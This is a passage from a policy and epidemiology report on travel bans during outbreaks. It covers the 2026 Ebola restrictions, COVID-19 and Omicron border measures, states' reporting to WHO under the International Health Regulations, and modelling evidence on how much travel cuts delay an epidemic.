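While protesting the restrictions on it, Uganda stopped direct flights to and from the DRC and suspended bus and boat crossings for 30 days. Uganda had a stronger public health case for restricting travel from the DRC than Canada or Bahrain did. It shares a long land border with the DRC, and most of its cases had come across that border, while Canada and Bahrain had not imported any.

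Still, Uganda's arguments against the bans also applied to its own. The DRC was reporting its cases, its traders depended on the crossings, and people who could not take a bus could walk through the bush.

WHO's formal recommendations left Uganda some room, because the one on suspending flights and waterways was addressed to the neighbours of affected countries, and Uganda was itself affected. WHO's more general interim advice that no country should close its borders did cover Uganda.

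By October, people were again travelling from the DRC through Uganda. One of them flew on to Nairobi and died there on 5 October. This was Kenya's first case, and eight more people in Kenya caught the disease. Another traveller tested positive in Nigeria later that month. Uganda's health ministry said she had been in the eastern DRC on business and had shown no symptoms while in Uganda.

On 23 October, the ministry barred anyone who had been in the DRC from transiting through Uganda and reintroduced traveller tracing forms. It insisted that the country "remains Ebola-free", according to allAfrica's *Uganda: Ebola - Uganda Restricts Transit for Travellers From DR Congo* (2026). Uganda's airport had now linked the outbreak to two other countries, and the government had an obvious interest in showing its partners that this would not happen again. But the ministry was asking travellers to disclose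 time spent in the DRC, which would get them turned back. It seems to have been aware of this problem at land borders, since it urged communities to report unauthorised crossings.

### Renewals through November

The American ban was supposed to be temporary, but CDC kept renewing it. *United States Extends Travel Ban To 3 African Countries* (Dada, 2026) lists renewals in September and October, after those of the summer. CDC issued another on 10 November, which runs until 10 December. By then the ban will have lasted nearly seven months.

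Each renewal could have been a chance to re-examine the evidence. In August, CDC wrote that the suspension depended on the outcome of an "ongoing comprehensive public health risk assessment", which was still unfinished in October, five months after the first order. A separate rule that allows such bans to cover permanent residents now runs until 25 May 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (2026).

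In October, CDC acknowledged that Uganda had contained its outbreak but kept it on the list, arguing that people were still arriving there overland from the DRC, many of them seeking medical care in the western districts. Sekyi (2026), in *US Extends Ebola Travel Notice for DRC, Uganda and South Sudan*, quotes this explanation and notes that CDC left out Kenya, which had just confirmed its first case. The Kenyan patient had travelled through Uganda, which gives CDC's argument some support. But in November the ban still covered Uganda, whose outbreak had ended, and South Sudan, which had never had a case, but not Kenya, which had recorded nine infections.

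WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, responded that travel restrictions and border closures had "no scientific backing" as a way to control outbreaks. He added that nothing in the Regulations states that closing borders will help. That is true, but the Regulations list refusal of entry among the measures WHO may recommend, so they allow that it may sometimes help.

By 3 November, Saudi Arabia had restricted travel from Kenya, and the Kenyan government asked it to review and lift the measures. Africa CDC supported the request in a statement published by allAfrica as *Africa CDC Stands With Kenya* (2026), arguing that "the mere presence of imported cases" did not justify such measures.

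The DRC had confirmed 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, and Kenya and Nigeria had begun the 42-day countdown to the end of their outbreaks. According to WHO, Tedros decided to continue the emergency on 18 November, a week before the date RTTNews gave. On 27 November, WHO updated its recommendations and asked countries to identify and assess travellers who might have been exposed.

At about the same time, Canada added another 90 days to its visa suspension, its quarantine and its entry ban on foreigners recently in the DRC, according to HeadTopics' *Canada extends Ebola travel restrictions for 90 days* (2026). The article reported more than 12,000 cases in the outbreak.

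The Bahraini and Bahamian bans were due to end in June unless renewed. None of the larger countries that imposed restrictions had fully lifted them by late November.

### What changed between 2014 and 2026

The main difference was how quickly states acted. In 2014, the first widely noticed bans came about two weeks after the declaration, and Australia waited eleven weeks. In 2026, the United States took one day. By then, governments had been through COVID-19, and some had laws, forms and airport procedures ready to use.

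The 2024 amendments to the Regulations seem to have made little difference to the bans. Their one substantive change to Article 43 was to add the option of consultations through the Director-General. This did not help Uganda challenge the bans by the United States and Canada, because both had rejected the amendments. Uganda could have used the option with Jordan or Bahrain, and may have done so without this becoming public.

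WHO's advice had also become more detailed, so governments that wanted an alternative to a ban had better guidance than in 2014.

Canada and Bahrain restricted entry in both 2014 and 2026. Kenya refused entry to travellers from West Africa in 2014 but kept its border open to travellers from the DRC in May 2026. By November, it was asking Saudi Arabia for the same treatment.

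## What did states do during COVID-19?

By 18 March 2020, seven weeks after the World Health Organization (WHO) advised against travel restrictions over COVID-19, all 194 of its member states had adopted some kind of travel measure. By the end of the year, more than half had completely closed their borders by land, sea or air. Many governments never formally reported their measures to WHO, although the International Health Regulations (IHR) require states to do so when measures significantly interfere with travel.

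### The advice of 30 January 2020

When Tedros declared the emergency, China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had 83 between them. The Emergency Committee told all countries that it "does not recommend any travel or trade restriction based on the current information available" (WHO, *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2020). Tedros issued the committee's advice as temporary recommendations.

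WHO asked China to screen departing travellers, and it asked other countries to prepare to find and isolate cases and trace their contacts. It also told countries that they "must inform WHO about any travel measures taken". That overstates the Article 43 duty, which covers only measures that significantly interfere with traffic, as WHO acknowledged further down in the same statement.

In its statement, the committee gave no reason for the travel advice beyond a reference to current information, some of which supported the opposite advice. All but seven of the 83 known patients outside China had recently been there, and the committee believed that countries could still interrupt the spread of the virus. A government might well have concluded from these two points that it should stop travellers from China.

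Caixin's *WHO Cautions Against Travel, Trade Restrictions as It Declares Coronavirus Emergency* (2020) reported the next day that many countries were already restricting travel to China, even though WHO advised against it.

### The first bans

North Korea closed its border to foreign tourists on 22 January 2020. Mongolia shut its land border with China on 27 January, and Russia closed its crossings in the Far East a few days later. On 31 January, the United States announced that from 2 February it would refuse entry to most foreigners who had been in China in the previous 14 days. Australia imposed a similar ban on 1 February, and New Zealand followed within two days. All three let their own citizens and permanent residents return.

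Grépin, Song and colleagues (2024) give the most complete count of such measures in *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year*. They started from a WHO database of government responses to COVID-19, checked and recoded its entries, and added missing measures. Their dataset has 11,431 entries for 237 countries and territories up to the end of 2020. The earliest is a measure that Taiwan adopted against travellers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day WHO learned of the outbreak.

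More than 60% of WHO's member states had adopted a travel measure before the declaration. Many had only introduced health screening, such as temperature checks, so not all of them had defied WHO. Over two thirds of the states with measures, or roughly two fifths of all member states, had gone beyond screening, though some of these had only issued travel warnings.

### How the restrictions spread

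WHO began to qualify its advice within two weeks. On 11 February, WHO's *Key considerations for repatriation and quarantine of travellers* (2020) acknowledged that measures significantly interfering with traffic "may have a public health rationale" at the start of the containment phase.

On 29 February, WHO (2020) still advised against travel and trade restrictions on countries with outbreaks, with some exceptions. It said restrictions could be temporarily useful in places with few international connections and limited capacity to respond, and could be justified at the beginning of an outbreak if they gained a country time to prepare, "even if only a few days". Any restrictions had to be short, proportionate, based on a careful risk assessment and regularly reconsidered.

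This exception came too late to help a government that had followed the January advice. If restrictions on travel from China were justified only at the beginning, much of that period had passed when WHO said so. The exception was more timely for Italy, Iran and South Korea, whose large outbreaks were just becoming known.

WHO also noted that several countries with entry bans or flight suspensions were now reporting cases. That did not show the bans had failed, because a country that delays an outbreak by a few weeks still eventually reports cases.

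Governments imposed many more restrictions in March. Grépin and colleagues found that the share of member states with measures aimed at Italy, Iran or South Korea rose from almost zero to about 60% within three weeks. Adoption peaked in the third week of March, when 177 states adopted measures, just after Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic. His statement had no legal effect, but many more restrictions followed it than had followed the emergency declaration.

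Before Tedros used the word "pandemic", only six member states had fully closed their borders. Within a month, nearly 35% had done so, and by the end of the year about 56%. The study counts a closure as full if at least one of the three routes was closed to everyone, so a country that sealed its land border but kept its airports open would count.

Almost 80% of low-income states closed their borders in 2020, compared with about 40% of high-income states, which relied more on a mix of measures. Grépin and colleagues suggest that closure may have been a last resort for governments without the means to test or quarantine travellers. It took until September for nearly all low-income countries to have some form of traveller testing.

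Over the whole year, quarantine was the most common type of measure, at 22% of entries, followed by testing at 18%. Border closures made up about 3%. The 11,431 entries include extensions and changes, so they are not all separate restrictions.

The dataset also can't show how long restrictions lasted, because its records came largely from the media and governments announced new measures more reliably than they announced the end of old ones. Small countries are probably under-represented because of the same reliance on media reports.

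COVID-19 was the first declared emergency in which every WHO member adopted travel measures. Between a quarter and a third of countries did so during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic, according to earlier studies that Grépin and colleagues cite.

### How many states told WHO?

By 9 March 2020, 45 states had reported additional health measures to WHO and given a public health rationale, according to WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020). That was 23% of the 196 states then bound by the Regulations. WHO's first announcement, on 6 February, included 22 of the reports.

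| WHO region | States that had reported by 9 March 2020 |
|---|---|
| Western Pacific | 15 |
| Americas | 13 |
| Europe | 12 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 3 |
| Africa | 1 |
| South-East Asia | 1 |

States most often justified their measures by citing their own vulnerability or limited capacity, and the way the virus was spreading. WHO did not say how many states reported a measure without a rationale, or how many met the 48-hour deadline.

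An exact compliance rate is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many states had measures they were obliged to report. Grépin and colleagues found that more than 80% of member states had at least one measure aimed specifically at China by 11 March. If all of those measures had required a report, fewer than a third of those states would have complied. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, since screening and travel warnings usually don't need a report. Habibi and colleagues cite a similar failure rate of more than two thirds.

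WHO shared the reports with governments through a secure website and two circular letters but did not publish them. Travellers and researchers could therefore see how many states had given reasons, but could not judge whether those reasons were sound.

Some of the disruption came from airlines rather than governments. WHO noted that airlines often suspended flights on their own initiative, because demand had fallen or they were worried about their crews, and that the Regulations did not bind airlines.

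### The longest closures

Australia, New Zealand and China kept their borders closed to most foreigners for about two years or more.

| Country | Closed to most foreigners | Reopened |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 20 March 2020 | 21 February 2022, for vaccinated visitors |
| New Zealand | 19 March 2020 | In stages from early 2022, fully on 31 July 2022 |
| China | 28 March 2020 | Quarantine on arrival ended on 8 January 2023; all visa types available again from 15 March 2023 |

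All three closed their borders to try to keep the virus out almost entirely, rather than to delay it by a few days. They also quarantined the people they admitted. Whether such a policy works depends on much more than the entry ban, including how early it starts and how many cases are already in the country.

The restrictions heavily affected the countries' own people. From March 2020, Australians needed government permission to leave the country, and limits on arrivals later left thousands of citizens stranded abroad. For two weeks in May 2021, Australia made it a crime for anyone, including citizens, to enter the country within 14 days of being in India. New South Wales charged returning adults A$3,000 for hotel quarantine, although Article 40 of the Regulations generally bars states from charging travellers for quarantine.

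New Zealand gave out many of its quarantine places by lottery. In April 2022, its High Court ruled that in some cases this system had unjustifiably limited citizens' right to return.

China complained in February 2020 that the American entry ban was an overreaction. Less than two months later, it suspended entry even for most foreigners with valid residence permits.

WHO's general advice had changed by then. At its third meeting, on 30 April 2020, the Emergency Committee did not repeat its opposition to all travel restrictions, and instead asked states to take "appropriate travel measures" and consider their public health benefits. In July 2021, WHO recommended measures "proportionate to the public health risk" and adapted to each country's circumstances, as quoted in *Importation models for travel-related SARS-CoV-2 cases reported in Newfoundland and Labrador*. This advice was easier to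 defend than the sentence of January 2020, but so flexible that almost any government could claim to be following it.

### The Omicron bans

South African scientists identified a heavily mutated variant of the virus in November 2021. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November, and the scientists announced it publicly the next day. That evening, the United Kingdom said it would put six southern African countries on its travel "red list" and suspend flights from them. On 26 November, WHO named the variant Omicron, EU governments agreed to restrict travel from seven countries in the region, and the United States announced an entry ban on most foreigners who had been in eight countries there.

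By 28 November, 56 countries had reportedly introduced travel measures because of Omicron, according to WHO's travel advice of 30 November. Israel and Japan closed their borders to nearly all foreigners, and Morocco suspended incoming passenger flights.

The variant had already spread well beyond southern Africa. Dutch health officials later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it. A Belgian patient with no known link to southern Africa had fallen ill with it on 22 November after returning from Egypt through Turkey. In Hong Kong, a traveller who had arrived from South Africa on 11 November had it, as did a guest across the corridor in their quarantine hotel.

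When the American ban took effect on 29 November, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany and Italy had all confirmed Omicron cases, but the ban covered none of them. It did cover Malawi, which had not confirmed any. A government trying to keep out Omicron had little reason to treat visitors from Malawi more strictly than visitors from the Netherlands.

The bans were easier to understand on the first day, when South Africa had the largest known outbreak, cases there were rising fast, and nobody yet knew how severe the variant was or how well vaccines worked against it. Governments could reasonably have wanted a few days to find out. That reason weakened quickly as cases turned up elsewhere, yet several governments extended their bans to more African countries instead of reconsidering them.

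South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were like punishing the country for its ability to detect new variants quickly. Its scientists warned that cancelled flights could cut off the laboratory chemicals they needed to study the variant. Tedros thanked South Africa and Botswana for reporting the variant and said he was deeply concerned that other countries were penalising them for doing the right thing. In its advice of 30 November, WHO warned that blanket bans would not stop the variant and could discourage countries from sharing data.

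This is the clearest case so far of states being harmed because they reported promptly. In most outbreaks, the country that reports first also has the most cases, so a ban could be a response to either. Here, many countries had the variant, but the bans mostly affected the region that had found it. It is less clear whether the experience made any government more reluctant to report afterwards, since a decision not to report rarely leaves evidence.

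The United Kingdom removed all eleven countries from its red list on 15 December, saying that Omicron was spreading at home and was so widespread that the list did little good. The United States lifted its ban on 31 December, when Omicron was causing record numbers of infections there.

### WHO's advice after Omicron

In January 2022, the Emergency Committee recommended that states lift or ease international traffic bans because the bans "do not provide added value". It said the spread of Omicron proved such measures ineffective "over time" (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *IHR Emergency Committee*, 2022). The committee also advised states to base other measures, such as testing, quarantine and vaccination, on risk assessments and to avoid making travellers pay for them.

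The committee was right that the Omicron bans had failed to contain the variant. But most of them covered only part of one continent and began after the variant had spread beyond it, so their failure is weak evidence about earlier or broader restrictions. Australia and New Zealand had kept most infections out for well over a year with much stricter restrictions.

WHO was more understanding a year later, when China abandoned its strict controls during a huge wave of infections. Several countries, including the United States, Japan and Italy, began requiring tests from travellers arriving from China. Tedros called such precautions understandable because China was not sharing enough information. WHO's response may also have differed because testing interferes with travel much less than a ban does.

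States had lifted most restrictions by the time the emergency ended in May 2023. WHO's *Additional health measures in relation to the COVID-19 outbreak, 2 August 2023* (2023) lists those that remained. Seven countries still tested all passengers and 28 tested those who were unvaccinated. Eight states required vaccination for entry, which WHO considered inconsistent with the Regulations or its current recommendations. Six of the eight were Pacific island states, which have few international connections and limited medical capacity. WHO had described these conditions in February 2020 as possible grounds for restricting travel.

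### Export bans on medical goods

In April 2020, the World Trade Organization (WTO) secretariat counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or restricted exports because of the pandemic. Most of the measures covered medical supplies such as masks, medicines and ventilators, and some also covered food. Only 13 members, counting the EU as one, had notified the WTO of their measures.

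WHO's January advice had opposed trade restrictions as well as travel restrictions. But the export bans were meant to keep scarce goods at home, not to stop the virus from crossing a border, so they probably fell outside Article 43 and mainly raised questions of trade law.

### What the official reviews concluded

The first official criticism came in May 2020 from the independent committee that oversees WHO's emergency work. Devex's *WHO's independent body recommends review to draw lessons from pandemic* reports that the committee suggested member states might reassess WHO's role in giving travel advice, since 100 of them had gone beyond WHO's recommendations. The committee also questioned whether the Regulations' division of tasks between WHO and its members was still appropriate for a pandemic.

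The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Tedros had set up at the request of the World Health Assembly, reported a year later. Its chairs were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The panel concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020, about a week earlier than it did, and that most countries then wasted February waiting to see what would happen. It described the Regulations as a conservative instrument that did more to constrain rapid action than to help it.

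When the panel presented its report, Clark said that faster and wider travel restrictions would have seriously slowed the disease. If she was right, the January advice was wrong, and WHO was also too slow to change it. President Trump had made a cruder version of this criticism in April 2020, when he halted American funding for WHO and called its opposition to travel restrictions disastrous.

WHO's defenders can point out that the advice reflected what most experts believed at the time. Grépin and colleagues write that it was "widely believed" at the start of the pandemic that travel restrictions were ineffective and broke international law. They add that later evidence supports some measures, especially quarantine combined with testing, if states apply them early and to enough travellers. Many governments that ignored WHO instead barred visitors from only a few countries, and many never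 extended quarantine or testing to all arrivals.

WHO's blanket wording in January 2020 is still hard to defend. A month later, WHO said that the evidence was uncertain and that a short restriction might gain time. It could have said this in January and told governments how to use that time.

The Review Committee on the functioning of the Regulations during COVID-19, which also reported in May 2021, was more cautious. It found that most of the problems came from poor implementation of the Regulations, not from their design. In January, it had advised further study of WHO's role in travel recommendations and of states' incentives to meet their obligations. In its final report, it asked WHO to improve how it collected information on travel measures and asked states to base their measures on regularly updated risk assessments.

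## Do travel restrictions delay epidemics?

Travel restrictions can delay the arrival of an epidemic, usually by days or weeks. A 90% cut in travel delays it by about two weeks if cases double every four days, and by longer if the disease spreads more slowly. A few countries, most of them islands, kept COVID-19 from spreading at home for a year or longer, but they nearly stopped international travel and quarantined almost everyone they let in. Most estimates of the delay come from models, since no one can observe how the same epidemic would have spread without the restrictions.

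### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that cases in the source country double every *T* days, and that a small, constant share of infected people travel to the destination each day. The number of infected arrivals then also doubles every *T* days. A ban that stops a fraction *r* of travel still lets through a fraction 1 − *r* of them. Infected arrivals return to their old level once cases at the source have grown by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*), which takes log₂(1/(1 − *r*)) doublings. The delay is therefore about

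*T* × log₂(1/(1 − *r*)).

The formula also gives how long a ban delays the first infected arrival. Without a ban, the expected number of infected arrivals by day *t* is roughly *c* × 2^(*t*/*T*), where *c* depends on the size of the outbreak and the amount of travel. If infected people travel independently of one another, the probability that none has arrived by day *t* is e raised to the negative of that number. A ban multiplies the expected number by 1 − *r*, which is the same as moving the whole curve later by the delay above.

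Halving travel delays an epidemic by one doubling time. A 90% cut delays it by the time cases take to grow tenfold, which is 3.3 doubling times. If cases double every five days, a 90% cut gains about 17 days and a 99% cut about 33.

| Cut in travel | Delay if cases double every 5 days | Delay if cases double every 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 days | 11 days |
| 50% | 5 days | 15 days |
| 90% | 17 days | 50 days |
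| 99% | 33 days | 100 days |

The formula assumes that cases at the source grow exponentially, that travellers have no other route, and that no infected person has arrived before the ban starts. If someone has, the ban can still reduce later arrivals but can't delay the first, which is the main reason to act early.

A travel ban is more useful when the outbreak at the source is growing slowly. If the number of cases there stays constant, a 90% cut in travel makes the expected wait for the first infected traveller ten times as long. A long delay also gives health workers time to end the outbreak at the source, possibly before any infected traveller arrives.

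### Swine flu in 2009

*Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1* (Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues, 2011) simulated the influenza pandemic with a model called GLEaM. The model divides the world into 3,362 areas around transport hubs and moves simulated people between them according to airline and commuting data. The researchers chose the infection parameters that best reproduced the order in which the virus reached different countries.

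Air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40% in May 2009, partly because of government restrictions and partly because people chose not to travel. Bajardi and colleagues ran the model with and without that fall and found that it delayed the virus's arrival in other countries by less than three days on average.

The formula gives nearly the same answer. In the model, each case infects 1.75 others, and people on average become infectious 1.1 days after infection and stay infectious for 2.5 days. Cases then double about every 3.8 days, so a 40% cut should delay the epidemic by 2.8 days. This only checks the arithmetic, because the simulated epidemic also grows exponentially.

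The researchers estimated that a larger travel cut of 90%, starting on 25 April, the day after the international alert, would have delayed the epidemic by about two weeks compared with what actually happened. Even if the restrictions had started six weeks before the alert, the delay would have been under 20 days.

They also examined whether travel cuts could contain a pandemic at its source. Containment depends on how many new areas each affected area infects on average. If this number is above one, the epidemic can spread around the world. Some airports have so many connections that the number stays well above one even after large cuts, unless the disease is barely contagious.

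The delay depends heavily on whether other travel routes are also restricted. *Lessons from past pandemics*, a review of interventions against earlier epidemics, cites a model of Hong Kong in 2009. In the model, a 99% cut in air travel from infected regions delayed the epidemic's peak by up to two weeks, and restricting land travel from mainland China as well raised this to about three and a half weeks. Neither a 90% nor a 99% cut reduced the epidemic's size by more than 10%.

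### The closure of Wuhan

China shut Wuhan's airport and stopped most travel out of the city on 23 January 2020. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, modelled the effect with a later version of GLEaM. They fitted the model to cases other countries had detected in travellers, and estimated that infections were doubling every 4.2 days.

In the model, closing Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only about three days, because infected people had already left the city. *Changing travel patterns in China during the early stages* documents a surge of travel out of Wuhan before the closure, mainly for the Lunar New Year. Tian and colleagues likewise found, in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, that the restrictions came too late to stop the virus from reaching 262 cities within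 28 days.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Impact of population movement on the spread of 2019-nCoV in China* that there would have been 118% more cases in the following week without the travel ban. This is fairly close to the previous estimate, although the effect looks much larger as a percentage. When cases double every 4.2 days, they grow by 118% in less than five days.

The closure had a larger effect abroad. Before it, about 86% of the infected travellers who left mainland China came from Wuhan. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that the closure reduced exported cases by 77% in early February, which by the formula is a delay of about nine days. Exported cases rose again within two to three weeks as outbreaks grew in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities.

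They also simulated cuts in all international travel to and from mainland China, with and without a 25% reduction in transmission there.

| Transmission in China | Detected imported cases per day by 1 March, with 40% less travel | With 90% less travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 170 | 35 |
| 25% lower | 26 | 5 |

Reducing transmission by a quarter thus did slightly more than raising the travel cut from 40% to 90%. Governments outside China could restrict travel but had no control over transmission there. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* cites a model in which restrictions on travel from China delayed the virus most in Africa, by 11 days, and South America, by 9.

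### Flight cuts during the West African Ebola epidemic

In *Assessing the impact of travel restrictions on international spread* (2014), Poletto, Gomes and colleagues used GLEaM to model the restrictions that governments and airlines had imposed by the end of August 2014. They collected these from Twitter and news reports, and assumed the strictest version when reports were unclear. They removed 80–90% of the affected journeys from a database of 2013 flight itineraries, and kept the rest to account for other routes and poor compliance.

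As a result, air passenger traffic between the affected region and the rest of the world fell by 60%. Some countries lost traffic without banning travellers. India and the Philippines, for example, lost connections because Emirates suspended flights.

For each country, the researchers calculated the probability that Ebola would have arrived by 30 September without the restrictions, and how much longer it took to reach the same probability with them. The delay was negligible for the Americas and at most about a month for Africa as a whole. They summarised it as "only a few weeks", which understates some of their results. The delay was no more than a month for 56% of countries and longer for the rest.

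Otsuki and Nishiura (2016), in *Reduced Risk of Importing Ebola Virus Disease because of Travel Restrictions*, used actual arrival dates and a simpler statistical model, in which a country's risk depended on how closely air routes connected it to the outbreak. They estimated that the restrictions reduced the risk of importing a case by about 20%. This was a reduction of less than one percentage point, because most countries were unlikely to import Ebola during those weeks even without the restrictions.

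The 20% probably understates how well the restrictions worked while they were in force. Otsuki and Nishiura measured the risk from 15 July to 15 September but modeled the restrictions as starting on 8 August. Under their assumption of a constant daily risk before and after that date, even a perfect ban could have removed only about 60% of the total risk.

The researchers also had very little data. Six countries outside the three worst-affected ones received a first case during the period, but four of those cases were patients whom governments had brought home for treatment. That left two unplanned arrivals, in Nigeria and Senegal. The researchers also assumed that 75% of the relevant flight routes closed and did not measure the actual share.

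### When do imported cases matter?

A country with many cases of its own gains little from keeping out a few more. For an average day in May and in September 2020, *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19* (Russell et al., 2021) compared the infected travellers each country could expect without restrictions with its estimated new local infections. The study corrected official case counts for undetected infections.

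In May 2020, with travel at its 2019 level, imported cases would have made up more than 10% of new infections in 102 of 136 countries. In September, they would have made up 10% or less in 106 of 162. With more realistic 2020 travel volumes, imported cases would have made up less than 1% of new infections in 44 countries in September. These estimates are rough, and the plausible range for the last figure is 8 to 97 countries.

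Even a small share of imported cases can matter when a local epidemic is close to the point where it starts to grow exponentially. Of the 44 countries, 22 were far from that point, which made them the least likely to benefit from restrictions. Entry bans were most useful to countries with little local infection and many arrivals. Governments that closed their borders only after the virus was spreading widely at home often had little to gain.

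### What the COVID-19 reviews found

*International travel-related control measures to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* (Burns et al., 2021) covers 62 studies available by November 2020. This review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, uses GRADE, a standard method, to rate the certainty of each finding. All 31 studies of restrictions that reduced or stopped cross-border travel were modelling studies.

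| Outcome of travel restrictions | Studies | Estimated effect | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the community | 13 | 1.8% to 97.8% fewer in ten studies; mixed in three | Very low |
| Imported or exported cases | 9 | 18% to 99% fewer in eight studies; mixed in one | Very low |
| Time to an outbreak | 6 | Under 1 day to 85 days later in four studies; mixed in two | Very low |
| Deaths | 3 | 4.3% to 98% fewer | Very low |
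| Cases at the epidemic's peak | 2 | 0.3% to 8% fewer | Low |

"Very low" means the true effect is likely to differ substantially from the estimates, in either direction. Burns and colleagues concluded that travel restrictions "may limit" spread across borders. The wide ranges partly reflect real differences between countries, such as how early they acted and how much the virus was already spreading at home.

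The evidence on screening and quarantine was more direct, because researchers can count the infected travellers officials find. In all but one of the observational studies, checks for symptoms or exposure found at most 53% of infected travellers. Laboratory tests found 58–90%, and quarantine combined with screening found 68–92%. But these figures don't measure whether screening or quarantine delayed an epidemic.

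### Why is the effect so hard to measure?

Researchers can measure how much air traffic fell and when a country detected its first case, but they have to estimate when that case would have arrived without the ban, which is difficult for several reasons.

A fall in imported cases may come from an entry ban abroad or from better disease control at the source. *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a summary of earlier reviews, discusses an early set of studies that put the reduction in imported cases at 26–90% and the delay at up to 26 days. Many of those studies ignored the effect of China's measures in Wuhan, so they probably overestimated what other countries' restrictions achieved.

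Governments often restrict travel when their countries already have undetected cases. Comparing a country before and after the ban can then make it look useless, even if imposing the same ban a month earlier would have delayed the epidemic.

**Exempt travellers.** Most entry bans let citizens return, and they can carry the virus. If exempt travellers make up half of the infected people who would have come, even a perfect ban on everyone else delays the epidemic by only one doubling time. The first Ebola patients in Italy and the United Kingdom were returning health workers, whom a ban on foreigners would not have stopped.

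The apparent agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the main estimates for swine flu, Ebola and Wuhan all come from versions of the same model, GLEaM, and Alessandro Vespignani worked on all three. If GLEaM represents an important part of travel badly, the three studies probably share the error.

### The islands that kept the virus out

Some island states did much better than these models suggest. New Zealand went 102 days in 2020 without a known case of local transmission, and had recorded only about 50 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. Samoa, Tonga and Kiribati had no known community spread until early 2022. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa kept ships under strict quarantine and recorded no deaths from the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its population.

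If cases double every five days, a 99.9% cut in travel gains only about 50 days. The islands delayed their epidemics much longer, partly because the formula applies only while cases abroad grow exponentially. That growth did not last, since other countries slowed their epidemics and many people became immune. The islands also used quarantine to stop infected arrivals from starting an outbreak, whereas the formula covers only when infected people arrive.

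A made-up example shows how these measures combine. Suppose 100,000 people normally arrive each month and 1 in 200 is infected, or 500 in total. Cutting travel by 98% leaves ten infected arrivals a month. If quarantine catches 95% of those, one infected person gets through every two months, and contact tracers have a fair chance of stopping the resulting outbreak.

In New Zealand, the effect of border controls is hard to separate from that of domestic measures. The virus was already spreading there when the border closed. A strict lockdown helped eliminate it, and border controls then helped keep it out. The Pacific islands are stronger evidence for border controls because they had little or no virus for a lockdown to suppress.

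Geography helped keep infections low, but it was not enough. The United Kingdom left its borders largely open in early 2020 and had one of the worst first waves in Europe. China has long land borders, yet it kept infections very low for about two years with strict border and domestic controls.

The islands also used the time they gained. By mid-December 2021, New Zealand had fully vaccinated about 90% of people aged 12 and over, so most people had some protection when the virus spread widely in 2022. A shorter delay can also help if hospitals use it to train staff, set up testing and prepare isolation rooms, though many governments did little with the time they gained in February 2020. Bajardi and colleagues noted that the two weeks gained in their flu model could allow such preparations but were too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

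### What about the Ebola bans of 2026?

No published model seems to have estimated the effect of the 2026 Ebola bans. The closest work is Colizza's review, *Travel control measures during emerging epidemic outbreaks* (2026), published four days after WHO declared the emergency. Colizza, an epidemiologist, worked with Poletto on the 2014 study of Ebola flight cuts, and her review focuses on the epidemic that study examined. She concluded that broad restrictions were unlikely to prevent international spread once transmission at the source was sustained, but could delay it by days or weeks. She acknowledged that the strictest COVID-19 border regimes had substantially reduced infections, at very high cost.

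The formula gives a rough estimate for 2026. Confirmed cases in the DRC rose from 101 in late May to 5,794 in late August, doubling about every 15 days. Testing was still catching up in May, so the true growth was probably slower. A 90% cut in travel could have gained a distant country seven weeks or more. From late August to mid-November, the total doubled only once, so a ban could in theory have gained even more time, but the formula becomes unreliable when growth is no longer exponential.

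These figures make the bans look better than WHO's criticism suggests, but the actual bans had gaps. American citizens could return from the DRC, including aid workers, who were more likely than most travellers to have been exposed. Kenya's first patient came from the DRC through Uganda, so a ban on direct flights would have missed him.

A long delay is also less useful if the risk was already small, as it was for most countries outside Africa in 2014. An imported Ebola case is less dangerous than an imported COVID-19 case because people with Ebola generally do not infect others before they have symptoms, so hospitals that recognise the disease quickly have a good chance of stopping it. The risk to a country was still not negligible, since the imported case in Kenya led to eight more infections.

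### Do such bans have "no basis in science"?

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, set out WHO's interim advice for governments there in *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) related to Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026). The document states that border closures and restrictions on travel or trade are usually the result of fear and "have no basis in science".

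If fewer infected people travel, the first of them will on average arrive later, as even researchers who oppose broad bans accept. Burns and colleagues rated most of the evidence as very uncertain, but they did not find that bans have no effect. WHO acknowledged in February 2020 that restrictions might gain a country a few days to prepare.

PAHO's reasons are mostly about the harm restrictions do. It warned that they push people onto unmonitored border crossings, damage local economies and make the outbreak response harder. The concern about unmonitored crossings is plausible for neighbouring countries, where people can cross on foot. It is much weaker for Canada, although a traveller could still hide where they had been or go through a third country.

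The harms to the response are plausible too, but they haven't been measured well either. Poletto and colleagues describe them as serious risks without estimating their size, as does Colizza. If WHO wants governments to weigh a few weeks' delay against slower aid to the DRC, it would help to know how much restrictions slow that aid.

Exit screening, which WHO prefers, also has weaknesses because a temperature check cannot detect an infection before symptoms start. It is still easier to justify than a ban, since it lets most people travel.

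Khabook described the evidence more accurately in *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). He wrote that restrictions delay the spread of disease rather than prevent it, and that the effect fades over time and depends on domestic measures such as testing and contact tracing. WHO could have said the same and still advised against the bans because their benefits were probably small and their costs probably large.

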